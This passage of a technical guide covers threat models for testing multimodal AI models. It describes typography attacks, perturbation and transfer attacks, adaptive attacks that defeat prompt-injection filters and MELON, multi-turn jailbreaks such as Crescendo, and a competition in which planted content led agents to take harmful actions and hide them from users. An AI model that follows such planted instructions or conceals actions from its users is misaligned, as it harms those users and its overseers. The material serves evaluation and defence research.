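An attacker can avoid that filter by putting the words in an image. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on models that take in images and text, lists perplexity and keyword filters among the defences that such "typography attacks" bypass. According to the survey, these attacks need no gradients, and people without training can carry them out.

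No norm usefully describes an attack that writes instructions into an image. Black letters on a white page change some colour values by the full 255 steps, so only a budget of ε = 1 permits them, and that budget permits every possible picture. A budget of 8/255 excludes black letters, which are the easiest attack. It permits very pale letters, eight steps darker than their background, but the norm is the same whether they spell a harmless greeting or an instruction to send someone's address. A patch limit can restrict the size of the lettering, but it doesn't depend on the wording either.

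The threat model should define the attacker's limits in words, such as "any readable text, at any size, anywhere in the picture", so that testers have to vary the text's appearance. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) describes adversarial text in many font sizes and visual conditions, and finds patterns of robustness specific to each model, so testing a single font on a single model is a weak test.

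### Do small-perturbation tests matter?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the small-perturbation game, in which an attacker may change an input only slightly, matches few real attacks. Their best-known example is an attacker who alters a stop sign so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Many papers consider this attack, but knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

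Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-perturbation threat model is "highly limited" and that a defence that passes this test may not be robust to realistic attacks. But they argue that a defence that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, and that the model's precision helps researchers make steady progress. The two sides hold similar views, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

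A user who may upload any image can upload every picture within 8/255 of some photo. If one of those pictures makes the assistant misbehave, the system has failed against this user too, as Carlini and colleagues claim. This requires that the app doesn't alter the pixels and that the user can find the picture, but most such tests give the attacker the model's parameters to search with. The implication is weaker for attackers whose input has to convey particular content. A spammer, for example, has no use for a landscape photo that fools the filter, because it doesn't show the advertisement.

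Even if the assistant passes, the test covers only images within 8/255 of a given photo. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, these make up less than one part in 10¹⁷⁷⁰⁰⁰ of all possible images. Most of the rest are noise, but they include every screenshot and every page of text, so Gilmer and colleagues are right as well.

For a product that accepts uploads, failing a small-perturbation test is a reason to fix something, at least if attackers can obtain the model or a closely related one. But a pass should not be cited in any claim about what users can do.

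### A study of robust image encoders

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) is a good example of careful work within small budgets. They replaced the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant with 7 billion parameters. The standard encoder is CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. A common defence, FARE (*Robust CLIP*, 2024), retrains CLIP so that attacking a picture barely changes its embedding, while the embeddings of clean pictures stay close to the original ones. Malik, Naseer and Khan instead used encoders whose training on captioned pictures from the web included adversarial images throughout.

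The attacker has access to all of the model's parameters and can change each colour value by at most 4/255 or 8/255. The stronger of the two attacks first runs against several correct captions or answers, then runs again at higher numerical precision on the pictures where it has not yet succeeded. The table gives average scores under this attack at 8/255, using 500 pictures from each dataset. Caption scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. Question scores are percentages of correct answers.

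| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Web-scale robust encoder, with the assistant also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Compared with FARE, the web-scale encoder gains 28 points on captions and 11.7 on questions, and it loses less performance on clean pictures. These are large improvements, but the attack still removes about half of the correct answers, or two fifths after the extra training. The difficulty of the test also depends on the attack as well as the budget. With a simpler attack at the same 8/255, the web-scale encoder's caption score was 64.1 instead of 41.6.

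The team also attacked the model with jailbreak images at budgets of 16/255, 64/255 and 128/255, each combined with about 1,200 prompts meant to draw out toxic text. At 16/255, the standard model gave 573 toxic replies and the best robust version gave 196. The results at larger budgets are harder to interpret because the standard model gave fewer toxic replies at 64/255 (503) than at 16/255, which is one of the signs of a faulty attack that Athalye and colleagues list. The counts for 64/255 also match, model by model, those that *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reported for 128/255, and the new model's counts are listed there under a different encoder. At least one of the papers has probably mislabelled its counts.

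A budget of 128/255 is too large to keep the attacker's changes hidden. A mid-grey pixel can take any value, and a white page can carry legible grey letters. The threat model therefore allows the attacker to add written text, but the attack algorithm is unlikely to produce any because it only adjusts pixels along gradients.

This threat model fits a system whose attacker has a copy of the deployed model, controls the exact pixels of the file and wants the photo to keep its appearance. A marketplace that captions listing photos with an unmodified open model comes close. The threat model fits poorly for a closed model, for a camera (where lighting alone can change the pixels by more than the budget), and for a user trying to jailbreak a chat assistant. Even the marketplace seller could change pixels by more than eight colour steps, for example by adding a line of text, which would not look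 suspicious because honest sellers often print "free delivery" across a photo.

### Perturbation defences that later met written text

Malik, Naseer and Khan's experiments include no attack with written text, but *Robust-LLaVA* tested FARE and similar web-scale encoders on HADES. This attack moves the harmful part of a request into the picture as text and adds a generated harmful image. Across 600 harmful instructions, it succeeded 62% of the time on the standard model, 56% with FARE, and 48% and 45% with two large robust encoders. *Robust-LLaVA* also tested attacks within 8/255 that tried to force a particular caption. Their success rate fell from 100% to 12% with FARE and to zero with the larger of the two encoders.

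The paper's jailbreak images make a fairer comparison with HADES, because forcing a caption is a different goal from obtaining a harmful answer. On those images, FARE cut toxic replies by 41% and the larger encoder cut them by 73%. On HADES, the relative reductions were 10% and 23%. Some protection carried over to HADES, but much less than the perturbation results would suggest.

The detector CIDER removes noise from a picture and flags the input if this changes how well the picture matches the accompanying text. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on jailbreaks drawn as text. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless text images, CIDER caught 1.0% of the attacks, fewer than flagging images at random at the same rate would have caught, probably because denoising leaves printed letters intact. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) also relies on denoising and tests its defence on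 perturbations of 16/255 to 64/255. Good results against those perturbations are weak evidence that the defence would work against readable text.

At least one defence carries over from perturbations to another kind of attack. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) proposes adding harmless material to the model's context when an input seems risky. Its tests covered both perturbations and FigStep, an attack that puts harmful instructions in the picture. FigStep's success rate fell from 28.0% to 10.5% on one small model and from 17.5% to 5.8% on another, with almost no loss of usefulness. The defence may carry over because it doesn't try to clean the pixels.

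Defences built for written text have their own drawbacks. *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the parts of CLIP that carry information about text. This raises accuracy on pictures with misleading labels by up to 22% but makes the encoder worse at reading, so the paper recommends it where the danger of manipulation outweighs the need to read. Even a better encoder may not improve an assistant built on it. *SCAM* (2025) built a LLaVA model around an encoder that resisted misleading text better on its own, but the assistant did no better than the original.

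*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edits the picture and leaves the model unchanged. The method finds the text most likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts and checks whether the answers agree. Its recovery rate is 68% to 75%, and its harm rate is about 1% or less. It suits a seller's photo with a false label on it. It is less suitable when a buyer asks the assistant to read a serial number, and it was not designed for a jailbreak, where the writing in the picture is the request itself.

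## Setting the attacker's knowledge and computing power

A seller who may change each colour value in a photo by eight steps still has to find a change that works. How hard that is depends on what the seller can see of the marketplace's system and how much computing they can pay for.

### What each access level permits

With white-box access, the attacker can compute gradients. Most of the perturbation attacks described so far work this way.

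*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) divides black-box access into two levels. At the higher level, the system returns probabilities along with its answer. Attackers can change the input slightly, see whether the answer they want has become more likely, and estimate the gradient from many such queries. At the lower level, the system returns only the answer. Some attacks still work, but they need far more queries. One such attack starts from an image that already fools the model and moves it step by step towards the original image.

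An attacker may also be unable to query the model, which some taxonomies call no-box access. For example, a seller who never learns how the listing check scored a photo has to prepare the photo on other models and hope that it works.

An attacker with more access can do everything that one with less access can. A defence that withstands white-box attacks therefore also withstands black-box ones, but a defence that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones. Carlini and colleagues use this to check the tester's work, since an attack that uses gradients was probably faulty if it fails where attacks without gradients succeed.

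Another weakness of black-box tests on commercial products is that they may not show why an attack stopped working. In 2023, researchers showed that attack text built on open models also worked on the largest commercial ones, and companies soon updated some of those models to resist it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* points out that outsiders still can't tell whether the models themselves improved or the companies merely hid the weakness.

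### Partial access to multimodal systems

A company may keep its language model secret but use an image encoder that anyone can download. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) published an early study of such cases, *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*. They attacked six models that use a meme's picture and text together to classify it as hateful or harmless. The attacker could change each colour value by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25 on a 0–255 scale. The table gives the share of correctly classified memes that a model misclassified after the picture was altered.

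| Attacker | What the attacker has | Memes misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The model and its parameters | 98% |
| Dataset access | The training data, used to build a similar model | 44% |
| Feature-extractor access | The public object detector that processes the picture | 45% |
| No access, skilled | Other public vision models | 12–17% |
| No access, unskilled | Random noise | 5–8% |

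An attacker with access to the object detector alters a hateful meme's picture until the detector's output resembles its output for a harmless picture with the same text. They do this without using the rest of the system. This attack worked about as well as one that used the training data.

The 98% applies only to models whose developers had retrained the image component. On the models that used the public detector unchanged, the full-access attack succeeded 24% of the time, less often than the attack that used only the detector. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the 24% reflects a poor attack. Evtimov and colleagues explain that gradients could not pass through one step of the detector, and they treat the figure as a lower bound.

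Retraining the image component did help in one respect, because an attacker then needed the training data to get similar results. The percentages probably don't apply to current assistants, since they come from small classifiers that were right only about 60% of the time before any attack. But the grading still works for a closed language model with a public encoder, or for an agent that receives its pictures as descriptions from a public captioning model. The threat model should give an access level for each component, such as white-box for the encoder, answers only for the language model, and refusals only for the filter.

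### Secrets that a defence may keep

Evaluators have good reason to follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that the attacker knows the defence. Designs leak through publications, former staff and experiments on the product, and a company can't easily change a design once it is out. The principle still allows some secrets, such as cryptographic keys. According to Carlini and colleagues, a secret is permissible if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system can't extract any information about it.

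A hidden system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model, passes the first test because the developer can rewrite it in minutes. It fails the second because users have often got assistants to recite their instructions, and even when an assistant won't recite them, each request it refuses still reveals something about them. The evaluator should therefore give the attacker the full text.

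A random image transformation, such as resizing each upload by a random amount, passes both tests if the system makes a new random choice every time. The attacker knows the range of possible choices but can't predict the next one. A single crop applied to every picture would be hard to keep secret, since repeated queries could reveal it.

Passing the tests makes a secret legitimate, but the defence may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues defeated random transformations by averaging over them. The attacker draws *n* transformations, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, from the known range, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

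$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\, s\big(t_i(x)\big)$$

Here *s* is the model's score for the answer the attacker wants. The resulting picture works under most of the transformations the system might pick. This attack cut accuracy to 0% for a defence that randomly resized and padded pictures.

An unpublished filter does badly on both tests, because replacing it means collecting data and training a new one, and an attacker can learn something about its limits from every refusal. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, yet Nasr and colleagues got past it in 90% of scenarios when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

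Researchers have broken two defences built around a secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats a missing key as a sign of attack. The attack worked without the key by redefining the task in a way that still let the detector repeat the key. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden, harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge. Keeping MELON secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but an attacker could remove that benefit by reading the published paper.

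### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the specific defence under test. Nasr and colleagues used such attacks on 12 published defences. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters, and the other two are Data Sentinel and MELON. Most of the original evaluations of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

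The attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result, selecting the best candidates and updating the method. They come from four families:

- Gradient attacks need white-box access. The team used one on a single defence, because such attacks are still unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for inputs that score well. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each sample.
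- In search attacks, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers came from an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading content that contains planted instructions. The table compares the share of scenarios in which AgentDojo's fixed attack and the search attack succeeded.

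| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
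| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The defences that rely on training did no better. In Meta SecAlign's original evaluation, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time against attacks that used reinforcement learning.

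GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every scenario even with no defence, so that test could not show whether a defence helped. The search then succeeded in three quarters of the same scenarios, using a median of 58 queries per success. Schulhoff's complaint about old prompts applies here, and developers may also have since trained their models on such attacks, so a fixed set understates the risk.

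The same problem affects attacks that use images. *PHANTOM* (2026) ran a fixed collection of multimodal attacks on 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were highly robust to MML, the most widely effective attack, but particularly vulnerable to another attack, CSDJ. A tester who had only MML would have rated these two models among the safest.

Human attackers remained the strongest. Of 29 scenarios that both the human participants and the search attempted, the participants together broke all 29, the best individual broke 75%, and the search broke 69%. However, reporting only the success rate per submission would make the defences look strong, because most single submissions failed. The rate was below 10% for 23 of the 30 combinations of defence and model for which Nasr and colleagues list it.

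The study tested only text attacks, which limits its use for evaluating multimodal systems. Gradient methods work better on pixels than on text, so adding an image input would probably not make these defences any safer, but the study didn't measure this. It also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside content, because planted text can't change the plan and the attack would fail in most scenarios. Such defences suit fewer tasks. Filters also made agents less useful. With Protect AI's filter, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

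### Whether to limit computing power

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works and treat the effort needed to break it as a separate question. Encryption also relies on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking good encryption would take more than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer comparable protection.

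Boreiko and colleagues, who tested attacks under a limit on the strangeness of text, instead report the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, that each attack uses. This measure doesn't depend on the hardware, so it lets readers compare attacks and see what each one costs. The estimate for running a model is

$$\text{FLOPs}\approx 2\,k\,d$$

where *k* is the number of input and output tokens and *d* is the number of parameters. Computing a gradient requires an additional backward pass, which costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total includes every model the attack uses, such as a judge or a second model that writes the prompts.

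The GCG attack searches for an effective string of tokens. It usually runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 in all. With 100 tokens per candidate and a model of 7 billion parameters, evaluating one candidate requires 2 × 100 × 7 × 10⁹, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs. The whole search takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the 500 gradient computations add less than 1%. A modern data-centre processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 15 minutes. In the invented threat model in the first section, the attacker has one processor for a week, which is enough for about 670 searches, or three for each of the 200 forbidden requests.

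Counting FLOPs can support the case for leaving them unlimited. In one example from Boreiko and colleagues, an attack on Llama 2 took 10¹⁴ FLOPs without their text filter and 60 times as many, 6 × 10¹⁵, once adapted to it. At the rate above, the adapted attack would still take only 15 seconds. They also chose a filter that needs little compute, partly because a more demanding one might seem robust only because it made attacks slow to run. The two groups therefore disagree less than their threat models suggest.

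The formula doesn't account for ready-made attacks. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a website uses no FLOPs, and some published attacks start from prompts that people wrote by hand. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers will soon block attacks that circulate publicly. That is less reassuring for a marketplace that runs an unmodified open model and rarely updates it. One skilled seller there could prepare photos for hundreds of others. The formula also can't be applied to a closed model with an unknown number of parameters, but the evaluator can count queries and money spent instead.

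It seems best to leave computing power unlimited when testing whether a defence holds, and to report how much the successful attacks used. A limit makes sense if the developer claims only to stop casual attackers, but the claim should then include the limit. The number of attempts the attacker may make on the live system is a separate choice.

### Transfer attacks on closed models

In a transfer attack on a closed model, the attacker computes the gradients on open models instead. The usual method for images starts with one picture, *x*, and a target picture that the attacker wants the system to "see" instead. The attacker looks for a small change δ that solves

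$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} D_m\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here each *f*ₘ is an open encoder, and *D*ₘ measures how far apart its embeddings of two pictures are. Using several encoders makes the attack rely less on the quirks of any one.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used five open models and tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each attacked model. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used four encoders and 100 pairs. In both papers, an attack succeeds if a judge model rates the attacked model's description of the altered picture as matching the target picture. The forbidden answers in the last row come from *Seeing No Evil* (2026), which prepared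 jailbreak images on one open model.

| Closed model | Attacker's goal | Budget | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Description of another picture | 16/255 | 56–61% | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Description of another picture | 16/255 | 76% | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Description of another picture | 16/255 | 81% | Jia and colleagues |
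| GPT-6 Astra | Description of another picture | 16/255 | 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Description of another picture | 16/255 | 61% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Description of another picture | 16/255 | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forbidden answer | 32/255 | 17%, 30%, 35% | *Seeing No Evil* |

These results show that keeping a model's parameters secret does not protect it from altered pictures. The exact rates are less certain. Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra's descriptions contained every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture only 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues ran Zhao's method on GPT-5.6 and got between 25% and 32%, about half of what Zhao's team reports for the newer GPT-6 models. Different pictures and judges probably explain more of this gap than any real weakness in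 GPT-6.

The choice of attack matters even more than the choice of model. Against the same six commercial models, with the same budget and open encoders, one older method succeeded 0.1% of the time, while Jia and colleagues' new method succeeded 75% of the time. A tester who used only the older method would have concluded that the models were almost immune.

Cleaning the picture helps somewhat. On 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the new attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective of six cleaning methods lowered it to 58.7%. The attacks were not adapted to the cleaning, so an attacker who knew about it might do better. The 85.5% rate without cleaning was 10 points higher than the rate on the full 1,000 pairs, perhaps partly because the team had chosen the attack's settings using samples of 100.

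Jailbreak images have transferred less well than images that change a model's description. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested over 40 open models and found almost no transfer, even between models with the same image encoder. Changing a description may be easier because the encoder only has to mistake one picture for another, while a jailbreak must also steer the language model. More recent attacks have weakened this finding. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong transfer after varying the image during the search and aiming for a meaning instead of exact words. *Seeing No Evil* also reports rates well above zero, though the closed models it attacked date from 2024. Evaluators should therefore test transferred jailbreaks directly instead of estimating their success from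 results on descriptions.

### Choosing the access level

The evaluator can start from what outsiders can obtain.

| What outsiders can obtain | Access level for the test |
|---|---|
| The whole system | White-box |
| One component, such as the encoder or a filter | White-box for that component and black-box for the rest |
| A related model, such as a smaller one from the same family | Black-box, plus transfer attacks built on the relative |
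| Only the product's answers | Black-box, plus transfer attacks built on several open encoders |

For a long deployment, the evaluator should assume the attacker has more access than the table gives, because parameters can leak, companies release related models, and attacks improve. Jia and colleagues' previous method succeeded 40% of the time on six models, and the new one succeeds 75% of the time on the same models. If a system can't be updated, or will run for more than about a year without another test, the evaluator should assume the attacker has white-box access to everything. The one-year threshold is a judgement. A developer who already has the parameters may as well run the white-box test from the start.

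An outside evaluator often can't do this with a closed product, but can still run the strongest black-box and transfer attacks available and report the success rate as a minimum. The third row applies to the marketplace's listing check if the check uses a closed judge from a family with smaller public models and the marketplace retests it every few months. If the marketplace builds the same judge into a camera app that it can't update, the test should be white-box.

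## Setting the number of turns, attempts and sessions

A seller who has used public models to prepare a photo still has to try it on the marketplace's system. If the first version fails, the seller can upload another the next day. The threat model has to specify a limit on how long the seller may keep trying, called the interaction length.

### Four separate counts

A single figure for "queries" or "tries" can combine four different quantities. Suppose a buyer wants forbidden advice from the chat assistant. Each message the buyer sends in the same conversation adds a turn. After a refusal, the buyer may be able to edit and resend the last message, which is a retry. Starting over in a new conversation is a fresh attempt. The buyer's sessions are linked if the assistant keeps notes between conversations or the company keeps a record on the account.

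| Count | What the system still has | What the attacker learns | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | The whole conversation, including any refusals | Each reply | Length of conversation, message caps |
| Retries of a turn | The conversation up to the edited message | The reply to each version | Message caps, whether the interface allows editing |
| Fresh attempts | Nothing | Everything from earlier attempts | Message caps, price, the attacker's patience |
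| Linked sessions | Stored notes, or flags on the account | How earlier sessions changed later replies | Warnings, suspension, deletion of stored notes |

The table assumes an attacker who reads the replies, which someone who plants an instruction in a web page may be unable to do.

The numbers of turns, attempts and retries multiply together. The invented threat model in the first section allows ten turns per attempt and 20 attempts per request, or up to 200 replies, but it leaves out retries. If the app lets users edit a message and the attacker does so three times at every turn, the attacker gets four replies per turn and the total rises to 800.

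The boundaries between turns, attempts and sessions are partly a matter of convention. In *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who has read a reply can continue, retry the turn, restart from any earlier turn, or stop. It therefore helps to report the total number of replies as well. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls these "target calls" and counts every reply the target model generates for the attacker, including refusals, blocked answers and replies obtained while warming up. Each reply in a batch counts separately.

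One call can also contain a whole conversation. The attack in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) writes both sides of a dialogue, including the assistant's invented earlier answers, and submits it all at once. On four open models, these dialogues succeeded for 97.5% of requests on average, compared with 73.5% when the same content was sent as one continuous message. Part of that gap is probably due to selection, because the search had kept the dialogues that worked in dialogue form. Even so, capping turns in an app gives little protection if the product's API accepts a conversation history written by the caller. The threat model should specify whether the attacker can write the assistant's turns.

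Memory between sessions can help both the attacker and the company running the assistant. An attacker might get the assistant to store a false note and exploit it a week later. On the company's side, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations. OpenAI also trained the model to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. A test that opens a clean account for every attempt leaves out these protections, so its result applies to an attacker with many accounts and probably overstates what someone with a single account could do.

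### Five multi-turn attacks under equal conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn jailbreaks on the same 159 harmful requests. Crescendo moves gradually from harmless questions to the harmful request, and Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) builds on small concessions. Chain of Attack (CoA) backtracks when a conversation drifts, and ActorBreaker approaches the subject through people or things related to it. X-Teaming uses several AI agents to plan and revise the conversation.

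In the first setting, each attack kept its original configuration and could interact with the model up to 50 times. In the second, each attack had at most 10 interactions and three retries per turn, and could not restart. The team also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree that the attack had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-5.

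| Attack | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | At most 10, own judge | Up to 50, three judges | At most 10, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Against GPT-5, Crescendo rises from last place to second, and FITD falls from second to last. Crescendo comes first on the three other models tested under the strictest conditions. The smaller budget lowered the five attacks' success rates against GPT-5 by 17 percentage points on average, and the stricter judging lowered them by 31. The smaller budget reduced the success rates of CoA, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming the most because these attacks rely on backtracking or starting again with a new plan.

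X-Teaming's success rate fell by 25 points when its budget shrank, even though nobody had added a defence. A developer who measures the undefended system with 50 interactions and the defended one with 10 could report that drop as an improvement.

Small differences in the results mean little. On GPT-4o, Crescendo did five points better with the smaller budget, probably by chance, since extra tries shouldn't hurt an attacker. Even under the stricter rule, it is uncertain which answers were really harmful, because all three judges are language models. In a long conversation, the assistant may give away most of the answer in earlier turns and then refuse the final request, so the success criterion has to specify whether the judge reads the last reply or the whole exchange.

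A new attempt can reuse the same strategy. When Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo's single strategy repeatedly with some randomness in the wording, it eventually did about as well as X-Teaming's prepared list of strategies. An evaluator with only one good attack should therefore still run it many times.

A success rate measured with a fixed budget can also hide the extra effort an attacker needs for each success against a defended model. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) tests a model trained to look for manipulation across the whole conversation before it answers. Across seven multi-turn attacks, the average success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model, and the attacker needed significantly more effort for each success.

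### Rankings that depend on the budget

He and colleagues compared 11 attacks that don't build up a conversation, giving each up to 100 target calls per request. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, an attack called TAP, in which a language model grows and prunes a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt and keeps trying, succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. A paper that reported only one of these budgets would have misled readers about which attack is stronger.

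CodeAttack uses eight fixed templates that disguise the request as a programming task. It succeeded 62% of the time with a single template and 95.5% with all eight. After the eighth call there are no templates left to try, so a larger budget does not raise the success rate. An evaluator who sees the success rate level off should therefore check whether the defence has held or the tester has run out of prompts.

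The budget in this comparison covers only calls to the target. An attack called ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.9 such calls per request across five models, but it may call the attacker's own model many times before each one. Because a company can limit or notice only the calls that reach it, He and colleagues count the two kinds separately. They prefer target calls to the FLOPs that Boreiko and colleagues report, but a threat model can include both, using FLOPs to measure the attacker's private preparation and target calls to measure contact with the live system.

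A low limit on calls offers little protection against a strong attack. He et al. combined the most efficient techniques into a new attack that succeeded on 85% of requests against GPT-5 within 20 calls. The best of the four older attacks they ran on that model reached 50%.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues plot success against the number of attempts for 50 harmful requests, counting each simulated dialogue as one attempt. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 5, where 4 means a nearly complete set of instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The table gives the percentage of requests that reached each score.

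| Model and minimum score | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, score 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters, score 4 | 40 | 74 | 90 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters, score 5 | 28 | 46 | 72 |

The paper's conclusion that attempts beyond the 50th bring limited benefit holds for the weaker models, but the last row doesn't support it. In that row, the rate rose by 18 points from the 10th attempt to the 50th and by 26 points from the 50th to the 100th. A test that stopped at 50 attempts would have missed more than a third of the requests that eventually produced a full guide.

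All the jailbreak studies above used only text. When an attack includes an image, the system may keep the image for later turns, shrink it or replace it with a description. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, whose threat model appeared in the first section, avoids this problem by sending the same adversarial image with every turn. If a product keeps uploads, sending the image once may be enough. Retries may also help an attacker more with images and audio, which can be changed slightly in countless ways without changing the request. The success rates above shouldn't be assumed to hold for images or audio, but evaluations with them also need a fixed budget and judge.

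### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the others, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

This formula, used in the first section for a filter that blocks 99% of attacks, is often wrong in practice because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has two scenarios, and the attack always works in one and never in the other. The average success rate per attempt is 50%, so the formula predicts near-certain success after 15 attempts. But the attacker succeeds in only one of the two scenarios, however many attempts they make.

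With *N* scenarios that have success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the correct average is

$$\bar P(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For more than one attempt, this is lower than the simple formula's result for the average *p* unless all the probabilities are equal. The curve from *ContextualJailbreak* fits this pattern. If all requests had been equally hard, success on 40% of them within 10 attempts would imply 92% within 50 and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 74% and 90%, even though the attack learned from its earlier attempts.

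### A competition in planting instructions

The best public data on repeated prompt injections come from competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent carried out a task for a user, such as sorting email, and the participant controlled one piece of content the agent would read. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hide this from the user in its final response.

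Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use tools several times. After seeing the result, participants could revise the text and try again, or submit it for judging. These conditions were generous, since a real attacker would usually know less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, but that is too strong, because a more skilled attacker could still do better.

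The same data give very different success rates depending on whether attempts, submissions or scenarios are counted. Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because participants mostly submitted attempts that already seemed to work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, 0.5% of attempts succeeded, yet participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and participants found a successful attack in all 37 scenarios.

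When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. This unreliability matters more to an attacker who can plant only one message than to one who can keep trying.

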